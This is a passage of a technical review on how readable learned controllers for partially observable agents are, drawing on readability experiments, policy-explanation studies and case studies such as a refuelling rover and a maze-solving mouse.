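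Azeem and colleagues computed a less extreme case, a four-node controller for treating heart disease. Its first node is easy to follow. The doctor orders an electrocardiogram and, depending on the result, either more tests or medication, and considers an invasive procedure only if a stress test is positive. In later nodes, the policy chooses between treatments at random, with different probabilities. Azeem and colleagues say these parts can be hard to interpret and suggest combining the controller with human expertise.

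The length of a path also matters more than total size when a reader wants to trace a run rather than get an overview. To find the agent's next action, a reader follows one path down one tree, which takes about 11 tests if the tree has 2,000 leaves and is well balanced. So a patient reader could predict single steps of the intercept controller without getting an overview of it.

### Twelve readers of flight software

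*Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* (Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, 2002) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested how well people could read the state machines that engineers write to specify aerospace software. People designed these machines, but like controllers, they consist of nodes and conditions for moving between them. Zimmerman's thesis, *Investigating the Readability of Formal Specification Languages* (2001), gives the scores for individual questions.

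The readers were twelve graduate students, six in computer science and six in aerospace engineering. They received a short introduction to state machines a week beforehand. The session had six parts, each about one feature of the notation. In each part, the students saw two to four versions of the same machine that differed only in that feature. They could use any version for the first few questions, then had to use each one in turn, and finally ranked them aloud. There were four kinds of question, from easiest to hardest:

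- finding a part of the specification, such as the condition for a given transition
- explaining what a line means
- applying the specification, for example to work out the output at an altitude of 1,000 feet
- changing it, for example by adding a transition

One part compared four ways of writing switching conditions. The machine was a speed-mode indicator from a flight management system, with the nodes Default, Economy, Max Climb and Edit. In propositional logic, with shortened names, the condition for Economy is:

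```
(FCC request = Economy    ∧  (Preflight ∨ Takeoff ∨ Climb))  ∨
(FCC request = AFS Speed  ∧  (Preflight ∨ Takeoff ∨ Climb))  ∨
(climb request = Economy  ∧  (Takeoff ∨ Climb))
```

The FCC is the flight control computer, and the words in the inner brackets are phases of the flight. The same condition as an AND/OR table looks like this:

| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
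| FCC request is Economy | T | T | T | · | · | · | · | · |
| FCC request is AFS Speed | · | · | · | T | T | T | · | · |
| Climb request is Economy | · | · | · | · | · | · | T | T |
| Phase is Preflight | T | · | · | T | · | · | · | · |
| Phase is Takeoff | · | T | · | · | T | · | T | · |
| Phase is Climb | · | · | T | · | · | T | · | T |

The mode is Economy if, in at least one column, all the facts marked T are true. A dot means the fact doesn't matter in that column. The other two notations were English text in numbered lists and a diagram of logic gates. One question was whether the mode could be Economy if the FCC requested AFS Speed while the aircraft went from descent to cruise. It could not, because every column requires an earlier phase.

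Nine of the twelve students ranked the table as the most readable version, and seven ranked the logic as the least readable. The average rank was 1.5 for the table, 2.2 for the text, 2.9 for the gates and 3.3 for the logic, where 1 is best. The logic was the shortest version and the gates were the longest, so the ranking did not follow length. Accuracy varied much less, as the students answered most questions correctly in every notation. The main exception was a question that asked them to edit the logic, which four students got wrong, mostly by mismatching brackets.

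This result does not favour the tables that controllers come with, which have one row for each observation and a value for every variable. An AND/OR table can leave out whatever is irrelevant. For the arrow from n0 to n1 in the cheese maze, it would need only one column, with a T for "right is open" and a T for "down is open". Azeem and colleagues compare their trees with formulas and decision diagrams but not with AND/OR tables, which look like a strong alternative. However, several students found the dots in these tables confusing, and 32 of the 48 cells above contain one. Zimmerman suggests leaving those cells blank.

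### What happened with the other five features

The other parts tested five further choices:

- **Overall form:** a graph, a table or text for the whole machine.
- **Macros:** named conditions that the specification defines in a separate place.
- **Internal events:** signals by which one machine triggers a transition in another.
- **Hierarchy:** groups of nodes, so that one arrow can apply to a whole group.
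- **Grouping:** transitions listed by the node they leave or by the node they enter.

| Feature | Machine | Preferred version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall form | Satellite control, 10 nodes | Table or graph (11 of 12) | With the table, computer scientists averaged 3.3 out of 4 and engineers 4 |
| Macros | Reference altitude, about 10 nodes | Without macros (7 of 12) | Running the machine by hand: 5 of 12 right with macros, 11 without |
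| Internal events | Altitude switch, 7 small machines | With events (7 of 12) | Adding a transition: 1 of 12 right with events, 12 without |
| Hierarchy | Digital timer, 18 nodes | With groups (12 of 12) | Half missed a transition in the version with groups |
| Grouping | Satellite control, 10 nodes | No clear preference | 9 errors by node entered, none by node left |

The students said the graph gave them a good overview but was awkward for questions about conditions. It took up three pages for only ten nodes. When they could choose, all twelve students used the table for the first question.

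The macros provide the most direct evidence about size. In the reference-altitude machine, macros called "Climb Conflict Situation" and "Climbing" reduce the table for one condition from eight rows and eight columns to three rows and one column. But the students had to flip back and forth to look up the macros' definitions, and fewer than half could run the machine correctly. Azeem and colleagues' skips may cause the same difficulty, because they shrink most transition trees but require the reader to go through several nodes. Still, eleven students found the version with macros easier to edit, and the accuracy comparison is based on only one question per version.

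The hierarchy shows why asking people which version they find clearer isn't enough. Everyone preferred the version with groups, but half of the students misread it and did not notice their mistake. When asked which nodes of the timer lead directly to the node "Time", they overlooked "Dead", which has an arrow to a group called "Watch On" that always starts in "Time".

Zimmerman and colleagues concluded that the grouping of transitions was not an important factor. The scores in the thesis suggest otherwise, although five of the nine errors were on one question. Controllers already list transitions by the node they leave, which should help readers predict what comes next. To work out what information a node stores, readers need the transitions that lead into it, so grouping transitions by the node they enter might be better for that.

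### How far these results reach

With twelve readers, only large differences mean much. The sessions took up to four hours, the machines were small, and many questions were too easy to reveal differences. Two students admitted to secretly using another version when they were supposed to use the text. Zimmerman thanks "my labmates and the rest of my subjects", so some of the readers apparently came from the group that had promoted AND/OR tables.

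Familiarity also mattered. The computer scientists finished in about three hours and the engineers in almost four, with similar accuracy, even though the engineers knew more about aircraft. A machine's readability therefore depends partly on the reader, and counting its parts doesn't measure this.

Applying the results to learned controllers raises two further problems. The nodes in these machines had names such as "Economy", so the experiment did not test how people cope with nodes that have only numbers. Zimmerman also dropped or edited several questions about which node the machine would enter next, because they took people far too long in trial runs. Predicting a learned controller requires answering this kind of question.

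Dulac, Viguier and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Visualization in Formal Requirements Specification*, describe two students who inherited a specification of more than 500 pages for an airliner's flight management system and turned some of its AND/OR tables into decision trees. One tree replaced six tables and five pages of text, but the students gained little insight until they wrote a plain question above each test, which made the tree larger but clearer. For instance, they labelled a test of whether the acceleration was below −0.01 g "Is the aircraft decelerating fast enough?"

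Dulac and colleagues also warn that an algorithm that minimises a tree may put the questions in an order that makes them harder to think through. The entropy method that Azeem and colleagues use takes no account of this. The warning comes from experience with one specification, though, not from an experiment. (Dulac and colleagues also write that every participant in the earlier study preferred the tables, but the actual number was nine of twelve.)

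### Larger experiments with related notations

In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (2019), Czepa, Amiri and colleagues asked 215 students to write rules about the order of events, such as the steps for approving a loan. Each student used one of three notations: linear temporal logic (LTL), which has a few operators such as U for "until"; a pattern language, which has ready-made phrases such as "precedes"; or a query language for streams of events.

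The rule that activity 2 must not happen before activity 1 can be written in LTL as "¬activity2 U activity1" or as the pattern "activity1 precedes activity2". The two are about equally long, but overall the students did much better with patterns than with LTL. On average, bachelor's students captured 28 per cent of the intended meaning in LTL, 38 per cent in the query language and 50 per cent with patterns. Master's students captured 31, 50 and 47 per cent.

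The students' confidence poorly reflected these differences. Bachelor's students believed their solution was correct in 35 per cent of cases with LTL and 37 per cent with patterns, although they said it was wrong more often with LTL (37 per cent) than with patterns (22 per cent).

Czepa and colleagues report that two earlier experiments, with 216 participants in total, tested reading rules rather than writing them. People saw a finished rule and a sequence of events and judged whether a given verdict, such as "permanently violated", was correct. This task is close to tracing a controller. Patterns were again the easiest and LTL the hardest.

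A node's memory is also a kind of rule about past events, so a familiar phrase would probably be easier to understand than a regular expression of the same length. But the experiments can't show that such phrases exist for learned nodes, because people designed the patterns for rules that other people often need. No designer would have thought of a pattern for "the mouse has seen green or white".

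*On the Understandability of Language Constructs to Structure the State and Behavior* (Paulweber, Simhandl and Zdun, 2021) gives some support to the idea that smaller is clearer. In this study of program structure, 105 students read formal specifications of three messaging systems. One group read specifications that used interfaces, which only list the operations that a part must provide. Another group's specifications used mixins, which can also add behaviour and stored data, and a third group's used traits, which can add behaviour but no data.

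The average scores were 53 per cent with interfaces and 46 per cent with each of the other two. Only the difference between interfaces and mixins was significant. In the short example that Paulweber and colleagues print, the interface version is the shortest, with 17 lines against 21. But students already knew interfaces from ordinary programming, so familiarity may explain the result just as well as brevity.

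The low scores are more informative for learned controllers. The students had received an introduction to the notation two weeks earlier and could bring it with them, but even the best group got only about half of the answers right. Engineers may not understand a controller just because it fits on one page.

### People who read learned policies

The closest experiment to this problem involves a self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 people a policy the car had learned. Depending on their group, participants saw the same behaviour described as a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, or one of two versions of a text. They predicted the car's next few actions before and after seeing the explanation.

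People found the text more usable but made better predictions with the tree. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), which appears to be an earlier account of the same study, reports that readers of the tree answered between 1.1 and 1.3 more prediction questions correctly than readers of the texts. On a separate score, the tree was 2.5 points better than one of the texts, and the program was 1.4 points better than that text. This suggests that layout matters even when the content is the same. Tambwekar and Gombolay also found that the results depended on whether people had experience in computer science and whether they had watched the car crash beforehand.

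This is good evidence that people can use a tree to predict what a learned policy will do. But the car's policy had no memory, so the readers never had to track the current node or work out when it would change. Most people also know how a car should behave, and they lack that knowledge when a controller is for an unfamiliar task.

*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes four experiments in which people used computer-generated flowcharts to play a game. They moved a monkey up a tree along one of six paths and could pay to see hidden rewards first. The experiments measured whether the flowcharts helped people make better decisions, which is a useful way to test a decision aid. But a person can follow a flowchart box by box without being able to predict where it leads.

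No study seems to have tested how well people understand automatically extracted or synthesised controllers with memory. Claims that such controllers are readable are therefore based on their size or on the impressions of the researchers who built them.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could give many people different representations of one policy and ask them to predict what the agent will do. For the maze controller, there could be three kinds of question:

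1. **The next action.** The mouse has gone up from a blue cell to the green corner and then right. It now sees yellow. What does it do? (It goes right.)
2. **The next switch.** The mouse is on a blue cell and the controller is in n0. Which observations, if they came next, would make the controller change nodes? (Green or white.)
3. **A changed observation.** The mouse starts in cell 11 and mistakes the white cell for a yellow one. What happens? (It carries on left to the green corner, turns round and reaches the cheese after 11 moves instead of seven.)

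The third question is the hardest because the reader has to combine the action and transition tables over several steps. Software can answer all the questions by running the controller.

To measure the effect of size, the experiment has to change only size. One group could get a controller with duplicate nodes and another the minimised version, both with decision trees and numbered nodes. Separate comparisons could keep the size fixed and change the node labels, for example from "n1" to "has seen green or white", or the order of the tests. Others could compare plain tables, AND/OR tables and trees.

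If the machines being compared have different nodes, they switch nodes at different times, so the second question should be about behaviour, such as when the mouse will next change direction. The versions must also behave the same way after a sensor error. The maze's alternative controller, with nodes m0 and m1, has no action for green in m1, so the third question has no answer there.

One group should see only the maze and the mouse's goal, to show how much people can guess. Some questions should involve surprising behaviour, such as the detour from the cell directly above the cheese. Participants should also say how confident they are, since the readers of the digital timer didn't notice their errors.

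The experiment would need far more than twelve people. If each person answered one question, and 50 per cent answered correctly with one version and 65 per cent with the other, researchers would need about 170 readers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to include larger controllers, such as the nine-node "avoid" controller, because results from the maze might not apply to them.

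If people consistently predict better with the smaller version when everything else is equal, researchers can reasonably measure size instead of asking people. If labels or the order of the tests matter more than size, researchers have been minimising the wrong thing. People might also predict the next action well but the effect of a changed observation badly. Small trees would then help people look things up but not understand the policy.

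The mistake in Azeem and colleagues' transition table, where blue wrongly leads to n1, would make a good final task. Some readers could get the faulty table and others the equally faulty tree, and both groups would say whether any mouse ends up in a trap.

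## Whether goals and reasons for switching can be read off the rules

Someone who knows the rules, such as "in n0, go up on blue", can predict every move of the mouse in the maze and still be unable to say why a mouse that starts directly above the cheese climbs away from it. To explain the detour, they also need to know the goal (what the sub-policy brings about) and the reason for the switch (why another sub-policy works better from then on). The transition tree of n0 shows that the controller switches to n1 when the ways right and down are both open, but not why switching helps the mouse.

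In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues describe a similar gap for agents in general. Methods that measure how much each input influenced an action don't show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. The paper adds that even communicating what a policy is meant to accomplish can be hard, and it lists how to explain an agent's changes of plan as an open question.

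A "why" question can be answered with a cause or a purpose, but a controller's rules contain only causes. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cook who puts a pot on the hob. The cause might be that the pot is full of water and the hob is free, but the cook would more likely mention wanting to make pasta. The paper cites psychological research in which about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour gave a purpose.

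### A rover that drives in circles

The most instructive of Azeem and colleagues' case studies is "refuel", in which a rover has to cross a 6 × 6 grid from the north-west corner to the south-east corner:

```
 S  .  .  .  .  .      S  start, with a fuel station
 .  .  .  .  .  .      F  second fuel station
 .  .  F  .  .  .      X  obstacle
 .  .  .  .  .  .      G  target
 .  .  .  .  X  .
 .  .  .  .  .  G
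```

The rover can't sense its position, but it can sense which directions are open, roughly how much fuel it has, whether it can refuel, and whether it is at the start, the obstacle, the target or a fuel station. A full tank lasts eight moves. The ground is slippery, so a move sometimes carries the rover two cells instead of one, for the same amount of fuel.

The controller has five nodes, with 50 action rows and 555 transition rows. In the first node, the rover can't go north or west from the corner, so it goes south. North is now open, and the rover goes east. If it hasn't reached the second station, it then goes north to a wall and west to another, which brings it back to the corner, where it refuels and starts again. After it refuels at the second station, the controller switches nodes, and the rover goes south to the bottom edge and then east to the target.

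Azeem and colleagues report that the trees gave them rules like "go south at the start" and "at some point the direction changes to east, then north, then west". A person had to turn these into "we are going in circles", which is a much better summary but still describes the rover's path rather than its goal. Azeem and colleagues identify the goal as reaching the second station, which was a subgoal in the procedure that computed the controller.

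The layout of the grid explains why the rover circles to reach this goal. The second station is two cells south and two cells east of the start, but the rover makes only one move in each direction before it turns north, so it reaches the station only if it slips on both moves. If it doesn't, the loop home takes four or five moves, which a full tank always covers. Each loop is therefore an attempt to reach the station, and a failed attempt doesn't leave the rover out of fuel. The rover can't just make two moves in each direction, because the sub-policy has no memory for counting moves and the cells away from the walls look much the same.

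The reason for the switch is fuel. The target is ten cells from the start, so even a rover that never slipped would run out on the way. From the second station the target is six cells away, and a full tank is certain to be enough. The trees don't include distances, tank size or slipping, so the reader has to get these from the model of the environment.

The "goal" describes what the rules achieve in this particular grid, and doesn't imply that the rover would adapt its behaviour to reach the station. If someone moved the station one cell further south, a rover with the same rules would keep circling and never get there.

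### Nodes that only count steps

In "obstacle", the nearly blind robot finds its way out by counting steps, and the rules are very simple. The seven action trees have nine tests and leaves in total, so six of the trees must be single leaves.

The robot usually switches nodes because it has taken a step, not because of anything it has observed. The reason it takes three steps west is in the map, and Azeem and colleagues only hint at it by asking readers to note one of the starting cells.

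A goal can belong to several nodes together. The three "west" nodes together line the robot up with the edge, which none of them does alone. In refuel, by contrast, one node covers all four directions of the loop.

An engineer could test this reading by removing one of the steps west. If the steps are there to line the robot up, a robot from the easternmost cell should then end up in a different column from the others. Danesh and colleagues' functional pruning similarly removes a branch to find out whether the agent needs it.

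### Choices without a reason

The heart disease controller is at first the easiest of the three to explain. The patient may have coronary artery disease or too little blood reaching the heart muscle, or the chest pain may be harmless. The doctor sees symptoms and test results but not the disease. The doctor can wait, order an electrocardiogram, stress test or angiogram, prescribe medication, or choose one of two invasive procedures, bypass surgery or PCTA. Bypass surgery is generally more effective than PCTA, but riskier and more invasive.

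In the first node, the doctor tests before treating. Any reader can infer that the goal is to find out what is wrong before doing something dangerous, because the variables have familiar names and people already know what medical tests are for. In the model, the doctor tests first because treatment without a proper diagnosis has a higher cost, but the trees don't include the costs.

The randomised choices in the later nodes probably don't indicate a preference between treatments. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if the policy gives PCTA a higher probability than medication, a doctor could take this as a preference for PCTA. However, the randomised choices occur where the solver, Storm, stopped exploring. If Bork and colleagues' method filled these gaps by copying the controller's choices elsewhere, the probabilities reflect what the controller does with other histories, not what is best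 for this patient.

Such a leaf has its rule because the solver did not work out what to do there. That explains the rule without giving it a purpose, and a doctor would want to know it.

Azeem and colleagues conclude that the trees gave them complete rules, but people had to supply the explanation. They write that people could do this in every case, whereas the original tables gave no such insight. "In every case" seems overstated for the heart disease controller. They also describe their trees as a first technical step towards real explanations, which fits the evidence better.

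### Why some controllers have subgoals built in

Every node of the refuel controller has a definite subgoal because of how the solver built the controller. The solver used the backwards method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020), which accepts a sub-policy only if it is certain to reach the target or a situation that an earlier round solved.

A reader who knows this can find the subgoals in the transition trees. The observations that make the controller leave a node for an earlier one are those the node's sub-policy had to reach. The reason for switching is always that an earlier sub-policy is certain to succeed from that point.

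A controller that is certain to succeed can still be very slow. Junges and colleagues point out that the set of winning situations depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. If the rover slipped on one move in ten, it would need 100 loops on average to slip on both moves of an attempt. At one in a hundred, it would need 10,000, and the controller would still count as winning. An endless run is also allowed as long as its probability is zero. So the rover may take a slow route because the method was not required to find a faster one.

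The subgoals aren't unique either. In the maze, a solver working backwards could first find the sub-policy of n1, which wins from green and white, or that of m1 in the alternative controller, which wins from cyan and white. The next node's subgoal would then be to reach green or white in the first case, and cyan or white in the second. A mouse from the left column takes the same path under both controllers, through the green corner to the white cell, but it achieves its subgoal at the corner under the first controller and only at the white cell under the second. The subgoal depends on the controller, so nobody could identify it from the mouse's behaviour alone.

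Other methods give no such guarantee, except where designers name the subgoals in advance. A search for the best controller of a given size scores only the overall result, and a method that copies an existing policy checks only whether the behaviour matches, so a node can be useful without achieving a specific subgoal. For instance, PAYNT's three-node controller for the 4 × 4 grid alternates between going right and going down, and neither movement serves any goal other than reaching the target. Exit conditions can also mislead, as with the parking car that switches nodes just short of its neighbour.

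### Summaries of a whole policy

Some researchers summarise an agent's behaviour without looking at its internal machine. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that describes a robot's policy and answers questions about when the robot takes a certain action, why it did something unexpected, or what it will do in a given situation. It works with controllers made of hand-written logic, tables or neural networks. A typical answer is that the robot goes north when it has the part and the delivery area is to the north. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues object that such answers cover only the immediate conditions and leave out the agent's goals.

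Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also show what is likely to happen next. They group states that the agent treats alike and draw a graph of the groups, with a probability on each arrow. To form the groups, they first sort states by the agent's action. They then split a group wherever a yes/no feature makes too much difference to the expected future reward:

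```
importance = (q0 − q1) · √(p0 · p1)
```

Here q0 and q1 are the average expected rewards without and with the feature, and p0 and p1 are the shares of states without and with it. Suppose half the states in a group have the feature, and the averages are −6 without it and −2 with it. The importance is then −4 × 0.5 = −2. Its absolute value is greater than 1, the limit in the experiments, so the group splits.

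In one task, the agent has to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Making item 3 also requires item 4 and uses it up, so the best sequence is 4, 3, 4, 1. The graph shows each action in context, so a reader can see that making item 4 for the second time leads straight to item 1. But to understand why the agent makes item 4 twice, the reader has to know that making item 3 used up the first one.

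The summaries stay small and fairly accurate. With data on only 10 per cent of the states, the method was right more than 93 per cent of the time about whether a feature mattered to the agent in a given state. As the tasks grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of groups rose more slowly than the number of items.

The formula considers one feature at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. In Laforest and colleagues' example, the expected reward depends only on whether two bits are equal. Each bit on its own can then have an importance of zero, and the group is not split. The method also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and has no memory. Applying it to a controller would require grouping combinations of nodes and observations.

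### Proposing a goal and measuring it

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add goals to such graphs by having people propose them. A "desire" consists of a set of situations and an action that would be desirable in them, such as delivering soup when holding soup in front of the serving hatch. The agent's "intention" is the probability that it will fulfil the desire, starting from its current state. This is a sum over all paths p that lead from state s to one of the desirable situations:

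```
I_d(s) = Σ_p  P(p) · P(desired action | last state of p)
```

Software attributes the intention to the agent only if this probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Two figures measure the explanation's quality: how much of the time the agent has at least one intention, and how often it fulfils the intentions it has. A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

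The test used agents that cook onion soup together in a video game, with three desires: to start a soup, to add onions, and to serve it. In one kitchen, a trained agent had an intention 77 per cent of the time and fulfilled it in 91 per cent of cases. In another, agents that specialised in serving had an intention only about 15 per cent of the time, because they mostly seemed to be idle.

The software found the gaps that needed explaining, and the researchers explained them using the recording. One agent had no intention for about 80 steps because both pots were full of soup and it was waiting for a plate while its partner kept passing onions. Later, the agent stood next to the hatch holding soup but kept turning to an onion on the counter. The researchers suspect it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never been in this situation before.

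An agent can be very likely to do something that isn't its goal. A mouse that starts in the right column of the maze is certain to go left on yellow. If someone proposed "go left on yellow" as a desire, the intention would be 1, although it is only a step toward the white cell. We can use the measure to rule out a proposed goal that the agent rarely achieves, but not to distinguish goals from intermediate steps and side effects.

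*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 recordings of a car in city traffic, each about 20 seconds long. The car counted as having an intention 75.7 per cent of the time and fulfilled it with 92 per cent probability. Most of this comes from "lane keeping", which the car fulfils by going straight, accelerating or braking in its lane, so nearly all ordinary driving counts. The car also counted as intending to ignore a stop sign 3.2 per cent of the time. In those cases it was likely to drive on, but a car that never detected the sign would get the same result.

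One recording shows how the method handles a change of goal. A car is moving into another lane when a second car cuts in without signalling. Shortly before this, the first car's intention to keep its lane is 0.993. Six time steps later, its strongest intention is to change to the right lane, at 0.589. But the car brakes, and the best purpose the software finds for braking is a 20 per cent chance of raising the intention to change to the left lane by 0.008. Montese and colleagues conclude that their list of desires probably lacked one such as avoiding a collision.

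The method detected that something had changed, and roughly when, without access to the car's internal machine. People supplied the reason for the change by looking at the scene. Montese and colleagues plan a user study on how such explanations affect people's trust.

Language models might do some of this work. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fits a decision tree to an agent's policy and gives a language model the path through the tree that led to an action. In a search-and-rescue example, one agent's path tests only for unexplored rooms, even though there is visible rubble to remove. This suggests that the agent is currently prioritizing exploration.

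Azeem and colleagues made the same inference from rules to goals by hand, but it depends on which tests the tree happens to contain. As with CanGoUp in the maze, the absence of a test is weak evidence that an agent is ignoring what the test would check.

### An explanation laid out node by node

Since no single method supplies rules, goals and reasons together, it makes sense to combine them. For each node, an explanation could state what has happened so far, what the sub-policy seeks, the few rules that matter, what ends it and what follows. For the maze, it would look like this:

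| | Node n0 | Node n1 |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | The mouse has not seen green or white since it entered the maze. If it is on blue, it could be in any column. | The mouse has seen green or white and has followed the rules below since then. If it is on blue, it is above the cheese. |
| What it seeks | The green corner or the white cell | The cheese, by way of the white cell |
| Rules that matter | Go up on blue. Go left on cyan or yellow. | Go right on green or yellow. Go down on white or blue. |
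| What ends it | The ways right and down are both open. | The mouse reaches the cheese. |
| What follows | n1, because yellow now has to mean "right" and blue has to mean "down" | Nothing |

The table explains why the mouse takes a detour from the cell above the cheese, because it shows that a mouse on blue in n0 doesn't know which column it is in.

The controller leaves n0 after green and after white because the rules of n0 would then send the mouse the wrong way, on yellow after green and on blue after white. The switch can't be explained just by saying that the mouse now knows where it is, since the mouse also knows this at the cyan corner, where the controller stays in n0. The rules of n0 still work there, because they take the mouse left to the white cell. Asking why the controller switches in one place and not another helps catch a reason that sounds right but doesn't fit the machine.

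An engineer can check the corrected reason by blocking the switch. If the controller stayed in n0 at the green corner, the action tree would send the mouse up into the wall forever. At the white cell, it would send the mouse left through yellow to the same corner. No mouse would reach the cheese, so the switch is necessary.

Software can fill in much of the table. It can take the rules from the action trees, the ending from the transition trees, and the next node from the graph. With a model of the environment, it can also compute where the agent could be in each node. The goal is available if the solver recorded what each sub-policy had to reach. Otherwise a person has to propose one, and software can calculate how often the agent's time in the node ends with that goal reached. A person still has to put the reason for the switch into words.

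Other controllers would need small changes to the layout. The three "west" nodes of the obstacle robot should share one entry, which ends after three steps whatever the robot perceives. Where the heart disease controller chooses at random, the goal entry should state that the solver had stopped exploring. In refuel, the first node needs a note that an attempt succeeds only if the rover slips twice, because without it the goal and the rules don't seem to fit together.

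The layout combines methods that different groups developed for different purposes, and nobody has tested it on readers. It also contains more text than the trees alone. A wrongly stated goal could be worse than none, because readers may trust a plausible purpose and stop checking the rules. Researchers could test the layout by adding it as another version in the maze prediction experiment.
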